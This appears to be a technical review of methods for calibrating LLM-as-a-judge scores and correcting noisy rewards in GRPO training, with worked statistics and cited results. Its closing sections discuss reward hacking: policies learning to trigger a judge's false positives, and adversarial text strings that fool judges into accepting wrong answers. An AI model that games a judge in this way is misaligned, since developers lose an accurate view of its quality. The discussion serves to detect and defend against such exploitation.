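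A well-calibrated judge's average probability equals the base rate, so using the batch average as the pass mark, like training on balanced data, favours a high J over fewer total errors. If 95% of the responses are good, the batch average is 0.95, and a response with a 90% chance of being good fails. Batch calibration also doesn't distinguish between a high average caused by a lenient judge and one caused by a good policy.

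When the judge answers "Yes" or "No", neither method changes the order of responses, provided they all share one correction. With ratings, the order can change because each number gets its own correction. For example, if a judge overuses 4, the correction might halve the probability of that rating and then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

| Response | Original probabilities | Average rating | Corrected average |
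|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on 4, 20% on 1 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| B | 30% on 4, 70% on 3 | 3.30 | 3.18 |

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) tested contextual calibration on ratings from five open models. The table averages the results across models. Rank correlation measures agreement with the human order, and squared error measures how far the ratings are from the human ones.

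| Task | Rank correlation before | After | Squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.68 | 3.01 | 1.49 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 | 2.86 | 0.97 |

The correction reduced the error by a third to two-thirds on three tasks, but increased it slightly for chatbot answers, the task most like reward scoring. On that task, the rank correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.20 for Gemma but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama.

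In their own method, Asato and colleagues ask the judge for random numbers and correct for those it picks too often. This did better than contextual calibration on summaries but had a lower rank correlation for chatbot answers. They also used human scores to choose the strength of the correction, so the method isn't label-free.

### Why these corrections can't make a scorer spot a bad answer

Suppose a developer replaces every score s for one prompt with f(s), where f is strictly increasing (f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b). The responses keep the same order, so best-of-N selects the same one.

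Pass marks don't help either, because a response scores above a mark t before the change exactly when it scores above f(t) afterwards. The same combinations of true and false positive rates are therefore possible before and after, so the highest J that any pass mark can achieve for that prompt doesn't change. If a bad response outscores a good one, any pass mark that accepts the good one also accepts the bad one.

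Balashankar and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing change to a scorer leaves its ranks unchanged. Such changes include adding an offset, multiplying by a positive number, converting log-odds to probabilities and GRPO's normalisation within a group. A scorer with an offset would therefore give the same ranks as its corrected version. Ranking against a limited number of references can create ties, which may affect best-of-N, but it can't reverse an order.

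The proof applies to one prompt at a time. Using a different f for each prompt can make a common pass mark work better or worse. If two responses to prompt P score 3 and 4, and two responses to prompt Q score 0 and 1, subtracting each prompt's mean turns both pairs into −0.5 and 0.5.

- If the higher-scoring response to each prompt is good and the other is bad, the best J for a common pass mark rises from 0.5 to 1.
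- If both responses to P are good and both responses to Q are bad, it falls from 1 to 0.

The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which one applies.

The proof also assumes that f applies to a response's final score. If that score is a sum, applying f to each part before adding can change which response scores higher. Suppose a judge grades two responses on two criteria. Response A has log-odds of 6 and −1, and response B has 2 and 2, so A has the higher total, 5 to 4. Converted to probabilities, A's scores are 0.998 and 0.269, and B's are both 0.881. B now has the higher total, 1.76 to 1.27, even though the order on each criterion hasn't changed.

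### Equalising the criteria in a rubric

Sums like these are common when a judge grades each response against a rubric. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, used the log-odds of "Yes" on each criterion and averaged them. They describe a judge's score on a criterion as

score = offset + gain × truth + noise

where truth is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The offset is the average score of responses that don't meet it, and the gain is how much higher the others score on average. For yes/no verdicts, these are the false positive rate and J.

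Criteria with larger gains have more influence on the total, even if the developer gives them all equal weight. An obvious remedy is to equalise them:

equalised score = (score − offset) / gain

Fan, Wu and colleagues used the true labels to do this, then measured how often the judge ranked a whole group of responses correctly by the number of criteria met. PointRubric comes with a true label for every criterion, while another model reviewed the responses in RubricHub-6. The figures show the share of groups ranked entirely correctly before and after equalising.

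| Judge and test set | Log-odds | Probabilities | Yes/no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% → 70.3% | 74.6% → 71.7% | 31.4% → 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% → 12.4% | 13.5% → 12.6% | 2.3% → 3.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% → 79.1% | 85.1% → 82.5% | 62.8% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% → 22.0% | 36.1% → 30.6% | 17.2% → 17.9% |

Equalising made the rankings worse for both kinds of graded score. Subtracting the offset can't be the cause, because every response to a prompt has the same offset on a given criterion. The harm comes from dividing by the gain, since the equalised score is

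truth + noise / gain

Suppose one criterion has a gain of 4, another has a gain of 0.5, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each score by its gain reduces the noise to 0.25 on the first criterion but doubles it to 2 on the other. If the noise follows a bell curve, the original total has a 98% chance of ranking a response that meets only the high-gain criterion above one that meets neither. After equalising, the chance falls to 64%. For a response that meets only the low-gain criterion, it rises from 60% to 64%. Equalising gives both criteria the same weight, even though the judge's scores on the low-gain criterion barely distinguish responses that meet it from those that don't.

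Part of the fall may come from how the researchers applied the formula. They estimated the offset and gain separately for each group, and left a criterion's scores unchanged if every response met it or none did. Mistral-7B's log-odds had an average gain of about 22 on PointRubric, so noise in the unchanged scores could easily outweigh the rescaled scores, which have a gain of 1. At least one criterion was left unchanged in 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups and 444 of the 565 RubricHub-6 groups. Probabilities have an average gain of about 0.7 before rescaling, so the mismatch is much smaller, and rescaling them lowered the share of correct rankings by only 0.9 to 5.5 points. Testing only the groups in which every criterion could be rescaled would show how much of the fall comes from dividing by the gain.

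Fan, Wu and colleagues propose a way to clip extreme scores without labels. For each prompt, their method pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that puts scores closest to their cluster's median. It then raises scores below the lower median to that median, lowers scores above the higher median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged.

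Suppose response A meets two of three criteria and scores 2, 2 and −3, while response B meets only one and scores 11, −3 and −3. When the scores are summed, B wins 5 to 1 because of one high score. The medians of the two clusters are −3 and 2, so clipping reduces the 11 to 2, and A then wins 1 to −4.

Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings in all four settings above, by 0.5 to 5.1 points. The smallest gain amounts to two more groups ranked correctly. On a separate PointRubric test set, clipping lowered Qwen3.6-27B's result by 0.6 points. Limiting only the high scores worked almost as well as the full method, with 1,004 correct rankings out of 1,964 compared with 1,007.

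The benefit was larger in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and three runs per method. On WritingBench, which scores writing from 10 to 100, the untrained model averaged 43.3. Training raised this to 45.8 with the average log-odds, 48.5 with probabilities, and 52.2 with clipped scores. The researchers did not train a policy on equalised scores.

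A better judge improved the rankings more than clipping did. On PointRubric, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the share of fully correct rankings from 75.3% to 84.9%, while clipping Mistral-7B's scores raised it to 77.2%. Clipping limits how much one overrated criterion can add to a total. But if the judge scores a response that fails a criterion above one that meets it, clipping can at best make the two scores equal.

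## Correcting scores with a small set of human labels

A developer can't tell from scores alone whether a judge is lenient or the responses are good. To find out, the developer can have people label a few hundred responses that the judge has also graded, then measure how often the judge accepts good responses and rejects bad ones. These two rates are enough to correct a pass rate, but they help much less with individual verdicts used to train a policy.

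### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's pass rate is J times the base rate, plus the false positive rate. Solving for the base rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated base rate = (pass rate + true negative rate − 1) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the correction to a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If this judge passes 60% of the responses, the estimated share of good responses is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The judge wrongly passes 30% of the bad half, which adds 15 percentage points to the pass rate, and wrongly fails 10% of the good half, which removes 5.

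The two errors cancel when 75% of the responses are good, because passing 30% of the bad responses and failing 10% of the good ones each affect 7.5% of the total. The judge scores policies below that level too high and those above it too low. A policy whose responses are good 30% of the time gets a pass rate of 48%, and one whose responses are good 90% of the time gets 84%.

The estimate can fall below 0% or above 100%. A pass rate of 20% would give an estimate of −17%, because this judge would be expected to pass 30% of the responses even if all of them were bad. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the judge's error rates on the new responses differ from the measured ones.

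The Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't require the labelled responses to have the same base rate as the new ones, but some alternatives do, such as prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's average error on the labelled responses and subtracts it from the new pass rate. If half of the labelled responses are good, the judge above overstates the share of good responses by 10 points. On a new set where 80% are good, it passes 78%, and subtracting 10 points gives 68%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the correct 80%, although it can have a larger sampling error than the alternatives.

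### How precise the estimate is

The approximate standard error of the estimate is

(1 / J) × √[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁]

where P is the pass rate on n judged responses, θ is the estimated base rate, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good responses, and TNR and TPR are the true negative and true positive rates. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The paper's version also makes small adjustments for limited samples.

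With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labels of each kind, the 50% estimate above has an interval of about ±10 points. Having the judge grade more responses is easy but shrinks only the first term, so even an unlimited number would leave the interval at ±9 points.

In simulations with samples of this size, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did. The paper also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as calibration labels. The correction removed most of the average bias in six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar strength.

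According to the paper, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge passes 30% of the responses, but its formula seems to give a number closer to 400. This is also an easy case, because the estimate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. At a true accuracy of 50%, the formula gives about 640 labels.

A weak judge makes the problem much worse because the formula divides by J. A judge that accepts 96% of good responses and 75% of bad ones has a J of 0.21, which is typical of the judges of programming feedback. Any sampling error in the pass rate or the two measured rates then grows by a factor of nearly five. If half of the responses are good, the same 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels give an interval of about ±25 points. Ignoring the judge and having people label 200 random responses would give ±7 points.

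Even the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 does worse than that. If a judge's two rates are equal and it can grade unlimited responses, using it beats estimating accuracy directly from the same number of human labels only if both rates exceed about 85%. With rates of 90%, this holds only when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. A better reason to use the correction is that one set of labels can serve many policies, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

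The choice of responses to label also matters. The paper recommends labelling about ten good and ten bad responses first, then aiming for

bad labels / good labels = (1 / pass rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / false negative rate)

For the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, a pass rate of 30% would mean using 160 of 200 labels on bad responses and 40 on good ones. The rule assumes that both rates are close to 1, so it can give a poor split for lenient judges. For the judge that accepts 75% of bad responses, at a true accuracy of 50%, the rule gives 85 bad responses and 115 good ones, while minimising the standard error directly gives 138 bad and 62 good.

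A developer also can't pick out bad responses before somebody has labelled them. If only 7.5% are bad, finding 100 bad ones takes about 1,300 labels. Choosing responses that the judge rejected would find them faster, but it would also make the judge look stricter than it is.

### A veto and a regression

Jain and colleagues tried two other ways of estimating how much of each model's programming feedback was valid. Their worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points on one model's feedback. A majority vote of 14 judges was still off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the feedback. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

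Their first remedy was a minority veto, which counts feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing verdicts made little difference, because the veto counts only rejections.

The veto was not much better at catching invalid feedback. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of the invalid, for a J of 0.26. Its estimates were accurate mainly because the valid feedback it rejected nearly offset the invalid feedback it accepted. At these rates, the two errors cancel when 93.9% of the feedback is valid, and the true share was between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of the six labelled models. If only 60% had been valid, the veto would have accepted 85% of the feedback. Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so another task might need a different one.

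Their second remedy was a regression that estimates each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates. It fits these 42 unknowns to the 196 pass rates that the 14 judges gave the 14 models. A penalty keeps the fitted values close to those measured from human labels, with the most weight on the true negative rates.

The labels are necessary because different combinations of judge accuracy and model accuracy can produce the same pass rates. Suppose a judge passes 60% of one model's feedback and 78% of another's. The judge could be perfect, with the models right 60% and 78% of the time. It could also pass 90% of correct feedback and reject 70% of incorrect feedback, with the models right 50% and 80% of the time. Adding judges doesn't fully remove this ambiguity. Without any labels, the regression's maximum error averaged 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced the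 error to the veto's level, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

The regression's 1.2 is the average error over six tests, each fitted on five of the labelled models and tested on the sixth, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest error over six models, so the two are not directly comparable. The models were also very similar. Guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error but needs about 5,000 human labels.

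It also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model's feedback, but the veto's rates probably differed between models. At its overall rates, the veto would have overstated the validity of GPT-4's feedback by 5.4 points, which is more than the largest error it actually made.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same errors.

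Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between a model's errors when it votes several times. On 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

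That example is a poor test of voting, because combining independent votes from a judge that is right less than half the time should lower accuracy, in this case to about 43%. Predictions for all the repeated-vote juries are better evidence. Their median error on these pairs was 7.8 points when the judge's errors were assumed to be independent, and 0.8 points when the measured correlations were taken into account.

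Repeated votes from one model are likely to agree, so the correlation between different models matters more. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. A veto can't catch errors that every judge misses either. Jain and colleagues' judges all missed the same 26% of invalid feedback, so even letting any one of them veto it would have caught at most 74%.

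### Correcting training rewards

Training needs a reward for each response, not just an accurate average. The backward correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to individual verdicts, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / J

For the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, a pass becomes 1.17 and a failure becomes −0.50. A good response averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0. The corrected reward is right on average, but a bad response that passes still earns 1.17, the same as a good response that passes.

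Corrected rewards vary more when J is small. For the judge that accepts 96% of good responses and 75% of bad ones, a pass becomes 1.19 and a failure becomes −3.57.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this correction and a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. The forward correction reweights the updates so that their average points in the same direction as it would with true rewards. One way is to weight each pass by the false negative rate and each failure by minus the true positive rate. For the judge above, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so good responses average 0 and bad ones average −0.6. Training then makes bad responses less likely, which raises the probability of good ones.

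If the error rates are constant, neither correction changes which responses training favours. The backward correction shifts every verdict by the same amount and divides it by J. The forward weights above are the verdict minus the true positive rate. GRPO's normalisation removes the shifts and the scaling. Verdicts of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do backward-corrected rewards of 1.17, 1.17, −0.50 and −0.50.

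### Where the reported gains come from

*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that ordinary GRPO cancels the backward correction, so the paper changes the step that divides by the standard deviation. In one version, which drops the division, the advantages in the example are ±0.83 with the correction and ±0.50 without it.

This scales every advantage up by a factor of 1 / J, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty's weight by J. The experiments used a weight of 0.01. For AceMath-7B-RM, the strict mathematics scorer, J was 0.59, so the corrected run was roughly equivalent to an uncorrected run with a weight of 0.0059, which a developer could choose without any human labels.

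This comparison produced the largest gain with a real reward model. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2% with the correction, a gain of 6.7 points. In three other comparisons on the same problems, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 4.5 points. An uncorrected run with a weaker KL penalty would have shown whether the measured error rates contributed anything beyond the effect of the weaker penalty.

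Chance may also explain part of the gains, since all the runs used the same random seed. In one test with artificial errors, the corrected run reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on exact rewards. The correction can at best make the average reward match the exact one, so the extra 5 points must have come from something else. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation.

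The experiments also removed GRPO's usual limit on how much one update can change a response's probability. In a shorter test with artificial errors, restoring a standard limit raised uncorrected accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0% at the lightest noise level and reduced the correction's gain from 6.7 to 4.0 points. But at the heaviest level, the gain rose from 5.6 to 7.7 points, so the missing limit doesn't explain all of the correction's gain.

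The other version still divides, but by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be if the rewards were exact. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics after training with two reward models.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected, usual division | Corrected, new division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

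The first two columns of results should be the same, because the usual division cancels the correction. If the two methods are mathematically identical, the 3.7-point gap between them for Llama3.1-8B-ORM must come from variation between runs, and it is larger than either gain from the new division (2.7 and 2.8 points). *Noise-corrected GRPO* instead treats the lower result for that model as evidence that the correction also needs the new division.

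The new standard deviation is also hard to estimate from the five responses sampled per prompt. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM's error rates, a group with four passes and one failure gives a negative variance estimate. The method replaces negative estimates with a small positive number, and dividing by its square root can make the advantages very large.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' corrections produced gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points when used with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues applied the corrections after GRPO's normalisation, which could otherwise have cancelled them. To estimate the checker's false negative rate during training, they had a small language model recheck about 10% of its rejections.

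If the checker's error rates were constant, uncorrected training would already move in the right direction on average, so correction could help only by changing the size or stability of the updates. Real checkers' errors are less uniform, and correction made a larger difference when rejections of correct answers depended on their format. In that test, the forward version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. Because the test involved wrong rejections, it provides little evidence about lenient judges.

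### Errors that an average rate hides

A false positive rate is an average over bad responses. If a judge always accepts one particular wrong answer, the backward correction gives that answer the same reward as a right one. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this kind by Zhu and Kang, who used a model's own wrong answers as the references for grading. In that test, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

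Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. There is little reason to expect a correction that uses constant error rates to work on them. Without division by the standard deviation, the backward correction would enlarge the advantage from a false positive along with all the others, so the policy might learn to trigger false positives sooner.

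Correcting scores with separate acceptance rates for responses with and without a suspicious feature could help in principle. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good responses either way, but accepts 50% of bad responses with the feature and 10% of those without it. With the feature, the corrected reward would be 1.25 for a pass and −1.25 for a failure. Without it, the rewards would be 1.13 and −0.13. Bad responses would average zero in both cases, so adding the feature would no longer raise their average reward. GRPO wouldn't cancel this correction in a group that contained responses both with and without the feature. But the developer would need to know about the feature beforehand and have enough labels to measure all four rates.

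### When the labels go out of date

The judge's error rates can also change as the policy improves, so old labels could be badly misleading. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, reports a verifier whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 with stronger generators. That drop was between different generators, not during one policy's training.

Suppose the true positive rate stays at 0.95 and half of the responses are good before and after the change. The pass rate then rises from 63.5% to 89%. A developer still using the old rates would calculate (0.89 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.63 and conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to 90%, although the policy had not improved.

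Evidence from training is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge graded medical answers, and the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, there was no such trend. In Zhang's programming experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests hardly changed.

A fresh audit should therefore use the current policy's responses, labeled by people who can't see the judge's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates, or J with an interval, at the start and end of training. Checks in between would give a developer time to stop a bad run. Thirty bad responses per check would be enough to detect a drop in the true negative rate from 0.68 to 0.17, but not a change of a few percentage points.

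The audit should also break down the rates by prompt difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. For GRPO, the developer should check how often a bad response scores above a good one to the same prompt.

Regrading each wrongly accepted response several times would show whether the judge repeats the mistake or made it by chance. If it repeats the mistake, the developer can look for a shared phrase, format or length and track whether the policy uses it more often as training continues. An increase would be a warning even if the overall false positive rate had barely changed.

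Developers can then train the judge on its mistakes instead of only adjusting its scores. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining a judge on short strings of text known to fool it. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found strings that made retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.
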